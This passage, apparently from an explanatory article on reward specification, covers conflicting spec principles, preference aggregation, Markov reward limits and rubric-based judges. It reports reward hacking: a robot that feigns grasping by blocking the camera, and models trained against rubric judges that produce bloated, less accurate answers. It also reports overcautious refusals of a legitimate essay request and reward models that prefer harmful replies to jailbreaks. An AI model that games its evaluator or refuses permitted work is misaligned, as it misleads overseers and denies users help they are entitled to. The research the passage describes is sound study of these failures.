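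### One reward model trained on two sets of instructions

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested hidden context on a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Each entry is a conversation with two possible final replies and a label marking the better one. Raters were instructed to pick the more helpful and honest reply for half of the entries and the more harmless one for the other half. The input to a reward model trained on the whole set does not include the instruction behind each label.

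The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on both. They then gave each model pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers. One reply in each pair was safe and the other harmful.

| Training labels | Prefers the harmful reply | Picks the more helpful reply to ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
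| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on harmlessness labels was safe but no better than chance at recognising a helpful answer. The model trained on both kinds of labels kept most of the helpfulness but preferred the harmful reply about a quarter of the time. A team would probably not have chosen that rate, which resulted from the mixture of labels and the way training combined them.

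The people who wrote the instructions wanted both qualities but had not specified how the reward model should trade one off against the other. The raters could have agreed about everything. Developers who write down their principles can have the same problem.

### Specifications whose principles conflict

Two sensible principles in a written specification may still require opposite things. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such conflicts on a large scale.

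Zhang and colleagues started from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, a language model wrote a user request that set the two values against each other. To make the requests harder, they then had versions written in which the user strongly favored one of the values. In one request, the user has a board meeting in 30 minutes and wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will cut costs by half. After discarding failed attempts, they had more than 410,000 scenarios.

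Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to each scenario. For each one, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it). The researchers used that scale to score all twelve answers, including Claude 4 Opus's own. They measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores for whichever of the two values divided the models more. They counted a standard deviation of 1.5 or above as high, which means at least two models were three or more points apart. In a varied subset of 300,000 scenarios, more than 70,000 divided most of the models substantially.

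The researchers tested five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published Model Spec to find out whether disagreement pointed to faults in a specification. Three judge models from different companies read the spec and decided by majority vote whether each answer complied. An answer failed if the verdict was "non-compliant" or "ambiguous".

| 1,000 scenarios drawn from | All five models pass | All five models fail |
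|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among the twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

The last column matters most because if five models give very different answers and none of them complies, there may be no answer that would. Universal failure was 4.6 times as common in scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed as in scenarios drawn at random. In a finer breakdown, it rose from 0.7% of scenarios with low disagreement to 9.7% of those with high disagreement.

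The researchers read the flagged cases and found real contradictions in the spec. It tells models to assume that users have good intentions, but also to avoid providing dangerous information. When a request could come from either a legitimate researcher or someone planning harm, the model breaks one of these principles whether it helps or refuses.

Disagreement still only shows where to look for problems. Even at the highest level of disagreement, all five models failed in only about one scenario in ten. The judges were language models too, and they agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In one case, a user wanted her great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in slang and emojis. One judge accepted a refusal because the spec lets a model push back in the user's interest, while another rejected it because the spec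 lets users transform their own material.

Agreement between models also does not show that a specification is sound. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues interpret the refusals as violating the principle that models should present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion, even though refusing fits the principle of factual accuracy.

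When two principles in a spec contradict each other, asking the people who drafted them, separately, which should give way can show why, which the text alone cannot. If they all agree, they had not thought of the case, and adding a sentence will fix the spec. If they disagree, the contradiction comes from a dispute they never resolved, and redrafting won't resolve it.

### Designers whose preference is unsettled

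Even a designer who works alone may not have a settled preference that an objective could match. Psychologists have found that people often form a preference only when someone asks for it, and that how they are asked affects what they prefer.

In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, participants chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saved nobody. Of these participants, 72% chose the certain programme. Other participants read the same two programmes described in terms of deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first, and only 22% chose it. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had earlier found that many people choose a safer bet over a riskier one, yet name a higher price for the riskier one when asked to sell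 it.

A designer who compares pairs of answers might end up with a different reward from the one she would get by rating the same answers out of ten. If she had no firm view before she started, neither reward would be a mistaken report of what she wanted.

Comparisons hide whether people disagree or have no preference, because they force a choice. Halpern and colleagues note that when each rater judges only one pair, an indifferent population and one split evenly between strong opposing views both produce a 50–50 result. To tell them apart, an investigator has to go back to the same people or allow them to say that they don't know.

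Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tried the second approach on 24 language models. Their results matter for reward learning because developers increasingly use models as raters, though they are not evidence about people. The researchers asked each model which of two values mattered more in the abstract, then had it choose between actions in 3,000 moral dilemmas, and compared the two rankings of values. Some runs required the models to choose, while others also allowed them to answer "equal preference" or "depends".

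When the abstract questions allowed these extra answers, the models chose them between 48% and 100% of the time. Excluding those answers made the remaining preferences better predictors of the forced choices in the dilemmas. For one large Llama model, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. So some of its preferences were fairly firm, and the forced format had mixed them with arbitrary ones. When the dilemmas also allowed the extra answers, many models chose them so often that too few definite choices remained to rank the values reliably, and the correlation fell to around zero or below.

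Designers can also be unsure what they want because of what philosophers call moral uncertainty. Someone may know all the relevant facts about a decision and still not know which moral view is correct. Full confidence in one's own view is hard to defend, because thoughtful people disagree about ethics and earlier generations were confident about practices that now look appalling. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord argue in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) that people should therefore give weight to several moral views in proportion to how likely each is to be right.

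The example of A and B can describe one such person. She is 60% confident in a moral view that slightly favours A and 40% confident in one that strongly favours B. She picks A if she follows the likelier view, but B if she also counts how much is at stake on each view. However, the 10 in the example assumes that both views measure value in the same units, which is far from clear. If they don't, a view can dominate her decisions simply because it assigns them enormous stakes. For views that only rank options, without measuring how much better one is than another, MacAskill and his co-authors recommend the Borda count, after giving arguments for it and considering the alternatives. Most developers don't do this before training a reward model that applies the same rule.

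### Why more data does not help

More scenarios and labels help when a designer lacks information. When designers disagree or do not know what they want, more data mostly gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. If 60% of people prefer A, a sample of 100 raters might put that share anywhere from 50% to 70%, while a sample of 10,000 will put it within about a point of 60%. The larger sample brings the reward model's lead for A closer to 0.41, but the 40% who care a great deal about B are no better off. Nobody chose the Borda count as the way to combine preferences, but the estimate converges on it.

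Further training can widen a small lead a great deal. Halpern and colleagues give the formula for the assistant's best response to a reward model when there is a penalty for drifting. In the example, if the assistant starts out equally likely to give either answer, it becomes

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = e^{\beta\,(r_A - r_B)}$$

A larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty for drifting. With $\beta = 1$, the assistant gives answer A 60% of the time, which matches the share of raters who prefer it. With $\beta = 10$, it gives A 98% of the time. This exaggerates the raters' modest majority, and collecting more labels would not have changed that.

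Who provides the labels also matters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that if the raters are an unrepresentative group of contractors, the result implicitly combines their preferences, not society's.

If each rater judges two pairs instead of one, then under certain assumptions developers can work out which types of people are in the population and what each type wants. The time people take to answer also gives some information about how strongly they feel. But even if developers knew exactly what everyone wants, neither the labels nor the scenarios would determine how much weight to give fairness. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half of the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but anyone who cares about fairness will prefer the first.

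### Choosing who decides and by what rule

The most direct remedy is for designers to make the choice openly. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that developers should decide explicitly who gives feedback, what kind they give and how to combine it.

One of several possible rules, the maximal lottery, picks answers at random, with probabilities set so that no other mixture of answers would beat it in a majority vote on average. For Ana, Ben and Chloe, it would choose to write, add a caveat or refuse, each with probability one third. This treats the three equally, but it gives different users different answers to the same request. When one option beats all the others, the lottery always picks it, so it would still choose A in the example of A and B.

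Halpern and colleagues describe Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a language model towards such a lottery by having it compete against versions of itself for the raters' preference. They also compare the methods' average value in the worst case, using $\eta$ to measure how reliably raters pick the answer they value more. When $\eta$ is large, the best possible average value can be at least about $\eta$ times what standard reward learning achieves without a penalty for drifting. For maximal lotteries the worst ratio is about half of $\eta$, and no rule can do better with one anonymous comparison per rater.

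Teams worried about manipulation can consider random dictatorship, a rule that picks one rater at random and follows her preferences. Raters have no reason to lie, since a rater's ranking counts only if she is picked, and then no one else's does. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses random dictatorship as its main example of a rule that rewards honesty. It treats this rule, maximising average value and limiting harm as different choices from the same set of possible outcomes. A rule that is good at rewarding honesty may be poor at maximising average value or limiting harm, and the same is true of rules that are good at either of those.

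Making the choice openly takes time and exposes the developer to criticism from whoever loses, which the developer could largely avoid by leaving the choice to an unexamined training method. It also requires someone with the standing to decide. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who, after three months of training, would serve for two years and choose three model constitutions from a pool of candidates. Companies that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train their models on one of the three. Selecting three documents instead of one leaves some room for disagreement, though the chosen documents could still contain contradictions.

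### Asking the public

OpenAI ran a smaller consultation for *Collective alignment* (2025), in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of a series of sensitive prompts. A language model ranked the same answers by applying OpenAI's Model Spec, and the participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

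OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest, and it plans to keep revising the spec. But it concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for future research, so the consultation was better suited to finding where OpenAI had misjudged a common view than to settling disputes. Participants also judged each behaviour in isolation, so they could say whether they wanted erotica, for example, without weighing it against the safety of children.

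*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset from the same participants that keeps more of their disagreement. It contains about 15,000 criteria for good and bad answers to 986 prompts. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion says that the answer should avoid religious commentary unless the user wants it, and another says that it should include the Islamic context. A shorter version of the dataset keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues say it often reflects the group's dominant views.

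Next, 982 people ranked new answers. The full version matched their combined ranking on 75% of pairs, and the short version on 76%. Because a combined ranking already favours the dominant views, this test could not have detected much of what a minority lost in the short version.

Deliberation suits unsettled preferences better than surveys do, because it gives people information and time to discuss it, while surveys record the opinions people already hold. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a November 2025 forum on which the lab worked with six companies, including Meta and Microsoft. The 503 participants, from the United States and India, read briefing materials, questioned experts and talked in small groups about AI agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf. They favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical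 and financial ones, but less so if the agent protected their privacy or had to get approval before completing an action.

That result is useful because it replaces a yes-or-no dispute with a condition that both sides might accept. But the briefing can also influence the outcome, as the wording did in the disease experiment. The lab had outside organisations check its materials for balance. For a separate exercise in October 2025, on a Colorado law about automated decisions, it compared 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado with control groups. This comparison helps separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of news events.

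All of this limits how many people can take part and how many questions they can consider. The Collective Intelligence Project reached 1,103 people in 69 countries with an online format in which participants voted on one another's ideas, but it cautions that the result is not a nationally representative poll. The Stanford lab has announced a broader forum on agents for 2026. No such forum can deliberate on the hundreds of thousands of conflicts that Zhang and colleagues generated, so developers still have to extend a forum's conclusions to cases the participants never discussed.

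### Keeping the disagreement in the system

Developers can build a reward model that records a dispute instead of settling it before training. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method that gives each answer a range of scores, which is wide when raters or instructions conflict. On the Anthropic data, the method detected the mixture of instructions without being given information about it. In one version, the answers' average scores accounted for 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the two combined.

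Recording the spread made the reward model safer only when each reply was judged by the bottom 1% of its range, which required it to do well even on its least favourable reading. When they ranked replies by average score, the two versions of the method preferred the harmful reply 30.5% and 32.1% of the time, worse than the ordinary model's 25.1%. Using the bottom 1% lowered the rates to 20.3% and 13.4%, with little or no loss of helpfulness.

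Judging by the worst reading is itself a rule for settling disputes, and it gives whoever objects most something close to a veto. This works well for jailbreaks, but it would work badly for information about the Pell Grant if a few users strongly disliked reading it. Because the method still learns from comparisons, it also cannot determine whether the minority in the example values B at 1 or at 10.

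Developers can also train several reward models, one for each cluster of opinion, and then show users several answers, draw one at random or let each user pick a system. Personalisation goes further and adjusts the reward to each individual. OpenAI says there will probably never be a single set of behaviours that suits everyone. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that people in both countries in the Stanford forum preferred agents adapted to their culture, and wanted the agent to ask them about it rather than guess from their location or language.

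Separate systems work when each user bears the consequences of her own choice, as with the tone of an answer. They don't resolve how a hospital should manage a single queue, or whether an assistant should help one person harm another. Each person also supplies little data, so her system has to rely on data from people who seem similar. Halpern and colleagues warn that a system fitted to a user's existing views may reinforce them and narrow what she reads.

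### Systems that ask

A system can also remain uncertain about its objective and consult people as it goes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalized this in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, also called an assistance game. A person and a machine share a payoff, but only the person knows what it depends on, so the machine has to learn this from what she does and says.

Such a machine has a reason to ask before it acts. Suppose it gives an action a 70% chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 30% chance of being worth −15. Acting at once is worth $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 15 = 2.5$ on average. If it asks first, and she stops it whenever the action would be harmful, the average is 7. Asking is better as long as the interruption reduces that average by less than 4.5.

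The calculation assumes she knows the answer. If she is morally uncertain but would reach a view after thinking it over, the question gives her a chance to think, and the machine should allow her time to do so. If she has no view, the wording of the question may create one, which the machine would then treat as a view she already held. Designers can reduce that risk by letting her answer "equal" or "it depends", and by asking again later in different words. They then need to decide what the machine does in the meantime.

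When several people are involved, a system's objective also depends on whose answers it learns from. A waiting-room system trained on the answers of the hospital's doctors would learn that danger comes first, while one trained on the nurses' answers would learn that severe pain can justify moving someone up the queue. Each system would become more confident with every answer, but the hospital would still have to decide whose answers count, preferably before a patient arrives in severe pain but not in danger.

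## When the designer knows the value but cannot express it

Suppose the hospital's doctors and nurses have settled their dispute and now agree about every patient. A nurse points to the man who should go next, and nobody objects. The developers still need an objective that a computer can score, so they ask the staff for a rule, but the rule they get ranks the man sixth.

Several things could have gone wrong. The software may score each decision separately when the staff care about how the decisions fit together, in which case the developers need a richer kind of objective. The records may leave out something the nurse can see, such as the way the man holds his side, in which case the developers need better measurements. Or the records may contain everything she uses, but she cannot explain how she weighs it. The developers can then try to learn her judgement from the choices she makes.

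### Recognising the problem

Designers who know a value but cannot express it typically agree on cases but cannot write a rule that reproduces their verdicts. To test for this, an investigator can ask several designers to judge the same past cases separately and then write a rule together. Someone else applies the rule to 100 new cases, which the designers also judge. If the designers agree with one another on 95% of the new cases but the rule matches their verdicts on only 70%, they share a view that the rule does not capture. If they agree with one another on only 70%, the problem is more likely to be disagreement among them.

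The cases have to be new because anyone can fit a rule to old ones by listing exceptions. The designers also need to have made a serious attempt to write the rule, since a poor rule written quickly may only reflect a lack of effort.

The way the rule fails helps show why the designers can't express the value. If they can't judge a case without asking what the system did earlier, the objective probably has too narrow a form. If they agree at the bedside but not when they see only the records, the records are missing a relevant fact. If they agree from the records alone and still can't write the rule, they are using knowledge they can't put into words.

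### Objectives whose form is too narrow

In reinforcement learning, a reward is usually Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current situation and action, not on what happened earlier. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that a designer cannot express some tasks as Markov rewards.

Their simplest counterexample has two situations with two possible actions in each, and the designer wants the agent to act differently in each situation. For example, suppose hospital software assigns one of two surgeons, Kim or Lopez, to each morning and each afternoon. The hospital only requires that nobody work both halves of the day. Afternoon follows morning whoever is on duty, so the assignments do not affect which situation comes next.

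The designer can reward each morning or afternoon shift according to who works it. Suppose she gives 3 points for Kim and 1 for Lopez in the morning, and 2 for Kim and 4 for Lopez in the afternoon.

| Morning | Afternoon | Acceptable? | Points per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | Lopez | Yes | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| Lopez | Kim | Yes | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Kim | Kim | No | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Lopez | Lopez | No | 1 + 4 = 5 |

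One acceptable rota comes first, but the other comes last, behind both rotas that overwork a surgeon. Different numbers would not help. Write $R_m$ for the morning rewards and $R_a$ for the afternoon rewards. Together, the two acceptable rotas earn

$$[R_m(K) + R_a(L)] + [R_m(L) + R_a(K)]$$

and the two unacceptable ones earn

$$[R_m(K) + R_a(K)] + [R_m(L) + R_a(L)]$$

Both lines contain the same four terms, so the totals are equal. If both acceptable rotas scored higher than both unacceptable ones, their total would be higher too, so no choice of rewards ranks them correctly. Adding up many days, or giving less weight to later ones, multiplies the morning terms by one number and the afternoon terms by another, which leaves the totals equal.

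Abel and colleagues show that the task still cannot be expressed even if actions affect what comes next. Any policy can be turned into the best one by changing the action in one situation at a time, without ever lowering the score. But the software cannot move between the two acceptable rotas this way without passing through one that has the same surgeon all day. Some unacceptable rota must therefore score at least as high as the lower-scoring of the two acceptable ones.

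"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" also gives an efficient procedure that either finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists. The procedure needs a complete description of the environment and of the acceptable behaviours, so it suits small problems better than complex settings such as hospitals. The paper also tested random sets of acceptable behaviours in small random environments, and nearly every setting produced some sets that no reward could express. The share of such sets rose as the acceptable behaviours became less alike. Because the tasks were random rather than ones people want, the experiment doesn't show how often designers run into this limit.

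The rota designer could pick one acceptable rota and reward that. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, confirm that a Markov reward can make any single policy optimal, as long as the policy is deterministic and does not change over time. They consider this too weak a standard, because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment. The reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training might produce. With the points in the table, a training run that narrowly missed the best rota could settle on Kim all day, even though the lowest-scoring rota is acceptable.

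Skalse and Abate also prove that Markov rewards cannot express most tasks with several objectives, unless a weighted sum of those objectives captures what the designer wants. Suppose a hospital must choose one of three fixed plans and rates from 0 to 10 how well each serves adults and children. The first plan scores 10 for adults and 0 for children, the second scores 0 and 10, and the third scores 4 for each. A designer who cares most about the worse-served group picks the third. With positive weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the third plan's weighted sum is $4(w_1 + w_2)$, but the first two plans' sums average $5(w_1 + w_2)$, so at least one of them always scores higher than the third.

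Risk aversion causes a similar problem. A designer may prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 to one with an even chance of earning 11 or nothing, although the gamble earns 5.5 on average. Economists represent this preference with a utility curve on which each extra unit adds less than the one before. Skalse and Abate prove that, at the discount rates used in practice, no Markov reward can reproduce such a curve across every possible sequence of events. Whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on how much the agent has already collected, and a Markov reward does not depend on that amount.

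They also examine instructions about what must remain possible, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". In a single known environment, the designer could list the states from which the agent cannot return and penalise them. The list would be wrong in the next environment, and people often use reinforcement learning because they do not know the environment in advance.

### When a single reward is enough

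Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when a Markov reward can express a goal. They describe the goal as a set of preferences over possible histories, and the preferences have to meet five conditions. Four come from the standard theory of rational choice by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

- The designer can compare any two options, though she may be indifferent between them.
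- Her preferences do not run in a circle.
- Mixing two options with the same chance of a third does not change which one she prefers.
- If she ranks A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.

The fifth condition is that an opening experience never reverses her preferences about what follows. It can only scale them down, by a factor that depends on the experience. If all five conditions hold, the value $u$ of an experience $t$ followed by a history $h$ is

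$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $r(t)$ is the reward for the experience and $\gamma(t)$ is a number between 0 and 1. The rota breaks the fifth condition, because the hospital prefers Lopez in the afternoon after a morning with Kim, and Kim after a morning with Lopez.

When only the fifth condition fails, the designer can still express her goal with a reward that depends on the whole history. In the worst case, computing that reward requires remembering everything that has happened, but often a little memory is enough. If the software stores the morning's surgeon as part of the afternoon's situation, the designer can give one point for every afternoon with a different surgeon. Bowling and colleagues note that adding information to the state also lets a reward express the risk-averse goal in their example.

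Memory doesn't help when the objective includes a hard limit. Suppose the hospital wants the shortest possible waits, provided that the average number of missed emergencies stays within a ceiling. Plan A is fast and exactly at the ceiling, plan B is slower but below it, and plan C exceeds it. Any gamble between A and C also exceeds the ceiling, so none is exactly as good as B, and the fourth condition fails.

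The remedy is to state the limit as a constraint instead of building it into the reward. Algorithms for constrained reinforcement learning maximise a reward while keeping another quantity within a stated bound, and other algorithms handle several objectives or risk. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposes a framework for stating certain constraints directly, but he finds no universal solution and advises choosing tools to suit each application.

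Chat assistants avoid part of the problem because a reward model scores each answer as a whole. The problem returns when developers care about how separate answers compare. Suppose an assistant should write equally good speeches for two rival parties. A reward model that scores one speech at a time cannot reward them for being equally good, just as the rota's reward could not reflect how the morning compared with the afternoon.

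*Expectation Alignment* (2024) adds the case of a person who misunderstands the environment. In its example, he is confused about what some buttons do, and no reward that looks correct to him produces the outcome he wants. The paper proposes asking him questions aimed at the likely causes of the mismatch. If explaining the buttons is enough to correct the reward, he was only missing information, and the failure was a lack of foresight.

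### Facts that training cannot check

Some values depend on facts that nothing in the training process can check. They resemble the unverifiable contract terms that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out that a program that scores mathematics or code is useful only because it has a verifiable ground truth to check against. For medical advice, the ground truth might be whether the patient felt better three months later. The developers could define that outcome precisely and agree on how much it matters, but still have no way to score an answer before then.

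In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to grasp an object by showing people video clips of its attempts and asking which looked better. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators knew what grasping was, but they could not judge depth from the video. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to see.

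*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simple model of why such gaps matter in training. It treats a judge's score $J$ as the sum of true quality, a bias and random noise:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

The bias $B$ is the part of the score that comes from features that impress the judge without improving the answer, such as length, flattery, or a claim to have met the requirements. Suppose a careful answer has a true quality of 6 and a bias of 0, while a confident one has a true quality of 5 and a bias of 2. The judge scores them 6 and 7 on average, so training favours the worse answer. Noise tends to cancel out over many answers, but bias doesn't because it favours the same features each time.

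Giving the judge facts it lacks can improve measurement. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on health conversations, using another model to judge its answers. When the judge rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a reference answer, the trained model scored 23.9% on 1,000 held-out conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with marking criteria written by doctors. When the judge could compare each answer with a reference answer, the score rose to 31.7%.

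For harder problems, nobody may have a reference answer. Assisted evaluation uses AI systems to help a person find what she would otherwise miss. William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2022 that people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when a model suggested criticisms. In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, people answered questions about a story they could not read, and two language models that could read it argued for opposing answers. The people were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

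In both studies, the researchers could check the relevant facts in a text, so they knew the help had worked. Showing that assistance works is much harder when nobody knows the answer. The assistant also needs access to the relevant facts. A critic cannot work out how much pain a silent patient feels from a record that never mentions it, so the hospital may do better to leave the decision about pain to a nurse and let the software handle the rest.

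### Values that people recognise but cannot describe

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise a face without being able to say how, and experienced nurses often recognise a deteriorating patient in much the same way. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge. It is a problem for anyone who has to write an objective, but less so for someone who only has to supply judgements.

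The researchers who trained the robot hand also wanted a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, which is awkward to define with a formula over joint angles and speeds. Instead, they had a person watch pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and pick the one that looked more like a backflip. They fitted a reward model to those choices and used it to train the robot, and the person compared new clips as the robot improved. About 900 comparisons were enough, and they took less than an hour. One of the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward by hand, but it produced a much less elegant backflip.

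The backflip was a favourable case. Anyone can see the whole movement, and people hardly disagree about what it looks like, so only a description was missing. Comparisons are also a slow way to convey a value, since each one only records which of two clips is better.

Language models let designers use words and examples together to convey what they want. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) consider a worker who wants software to negotiate her salary in a "versatile" style. She could point to a versatile negotiation but would struggle to write a reward for one. Their method puts a few of her examples in a prompt, and the language model GPT-3 then classifies each negotiation during training by whether it fits them, which determines the reward.

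In one test, an agent had to accept or refuse offers to split a sum of money, according to a user's sense of fairness. With ten labelled examples, a conventional classifier did about as well as GPT-3. With a single example and a short explanation, GPT-3 stayed accurate but the classifier did not. Removing the explanation lowered GPT-3's accuracy by about 32% on average. For most of these tests, Kwon and colleagues chose a simple rule themselves, such as refusing any offer below 30%, so they could check the results. Only a pilot study with ten users tested the method on preferences for which nobody had a formula.

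### Rubrics and model judges

Developers have since made this approach routine. In 2022, Anthropic trained an assistant using a short list of written principles, with a language model choosing which of two answers fitted them better. A general list has to cover every request, so developers now often write a separate rubric for each prompt. *Rubric Dropout* calls this standard practice for open-ended work. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), developers also use rubrics where a program could check the answer, for example to penalise faulty steps in a mathematical argument that still reaches the correct answer.

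The best evidence that rubrics help comes from Gunjal and colleagues. For each prompt, a strong language model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. Training with these rubrics raised the score on the same 1,000 health conversations to 35.9%, compared with 34.8% for rubrics written by people and 32.0% for rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer. In a separate experiment, a fixed list of generic criteria did worse than rubrics written for individual prompts, because it missed what each question required.

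Gunjal and colleagues also compared two ways of turning a rubric into a score. In the first, the judge checked each criterion and a formula added up the weights. In the second, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating. The second worked better overall. The reason may be that the weighting is partly tacit, in that people can list what makes a good answer more easily than they can say how much each item should count.

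The same small model, GPT-4o-mini, was the judge in both training and the main HealthBench evaluation, so the gains there may come from learning what that judge scores highly rather than from giving better answers. However, the best rubric method also scored up to 7% higher than direct ratings on a multiple-choice science test, which doesn't need a judge to assess answer quality.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also from Scale AI, examined this worry. The researchers trained models with either GPT-4o-mini or a stronger model as the judge, then had three leading models from different companies check the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. In medicine, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with GPT-4o-mini, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger judge.

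Both judges mistakenly passed answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, credited claims that the answers only hinted at, and accepted text on the right topic that lacked the required point. On HealthBench, much of the improvement from training with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, was real, since the model later lost only a quarter of it.

The study also found a failure in the rubrics themselves, separate from these failures to check them correctly. The three checkers compared the original model's answers with those it gave after training with the stronger judge. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without them. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers scored about one point higher for completeness, but about one point lower each for relevance and overall quality and nearly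 three points lower for conciseness. They were also less accurate.

The probable reason is that it is easier to list what an answer should contain than everything that could be wrong with it. About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% depended on accuracy or on leaving something out. Training therefore favoured long answers full of relevant-looking claims. The researchers call this evidence correlational, and they ran each configuration only once. Still, it fits what one would expect of tacit knowledge, since the people and models that write rubrics can recognise a bloated answer but don't list every way an answer can be bloated.

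Two recent methods are meant to limit the damage. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random part of each rubric at every training step, which makes it harder for the model to learn to satisfy a fixed list. Dropping 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best, and improved scores from a stronger judge by up to 3% on a hard version of HealthBench and up to 7% on a test of research questions. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubrics before training, and developers can combine it with dropout. Dropout cannot supply a criterion that the rubric's writer could not put into words, and repair can do so only if it happens to uncover the missing criterion.

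### Have language models removed the problem?

In a 2023 essay on the history of the value misspecification argument, the researcher Matthew Barnett claimed that language models had overcome much of this difficulty. People worried about advanced AI, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had long stressed how hard it is to write a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones as people do. Barnett argued that GPT-4 could do this about as well as an ordinary person, and that developers could just ask it. He concluded that specifying human values was easier than those researchers had suggested, but he did not claim that this made AI safe.

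Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, replied that this misread the argument. He had always expected a sufficiently capable AI to understand what people value, and thought the hard part was getting it to act on that understanding. Others replied that if a powerful system searches for whatever a function rates most highly, the function has to give sensible answers both to ordinary questions and in strange cases that nobody would think to ask about.

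The two sides partly disagree about what would count as solving the problem. Barnett's claim is about whether a model can recognise a value, while Yudkowsky is mainly concerned with whether a trained system will adopt it. Even a perfect objective does not guarantee that, as the agent that ignored the coin showed. For someone diagnosing a misspecified objective, the important question is whether the model's judgement can serve as an objective while another system trains against it.

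The medical rubrics partly support both sides. The three checkers could tell that the answers had become worse, so the models had the relevant knowledge, as Barnett would expect. But the objective built from rubrics and a model judge did not fully use it. Developers could instead discard the rubrics and reward whatever a strong model likes best. Gunjal and colleagues found that direct ratings made a worse reward than rubrics, but their judge was small. Nobody in the later study trained a model against the three checkers, which is part of the reason to trust their verdict. If someone did, the trained model might learn to exploit their biases too.

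Theoretical work suggests that aligning an agent almost correctly may not be enough to prevent disaster. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) models several ways of aligning an agent and derives conditions under which an agent with catastrophic values can still pass through an imperfect alignment process. The results depend on how accurate the process is and on what the true values are like, so they do not imply that every small error leads to disaster.

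*The Specification Trap* (2025) goes further and argues that no fixed objective can be adequate for increasingly capable and autonomous systems. It reasons that human values are plural, so no consistent formula captures them completely, and any formula will eventually meet situations it does not fit. The paper criticises objectives that developers never reopen and favours specifications that keep changing in response to what happens. The argument is philosophical and includes no estimate of how badly a particular objective would fail. Most designers also need something much narrower than a complete account of human values, such as a fair order for seeing people in a waiting room.

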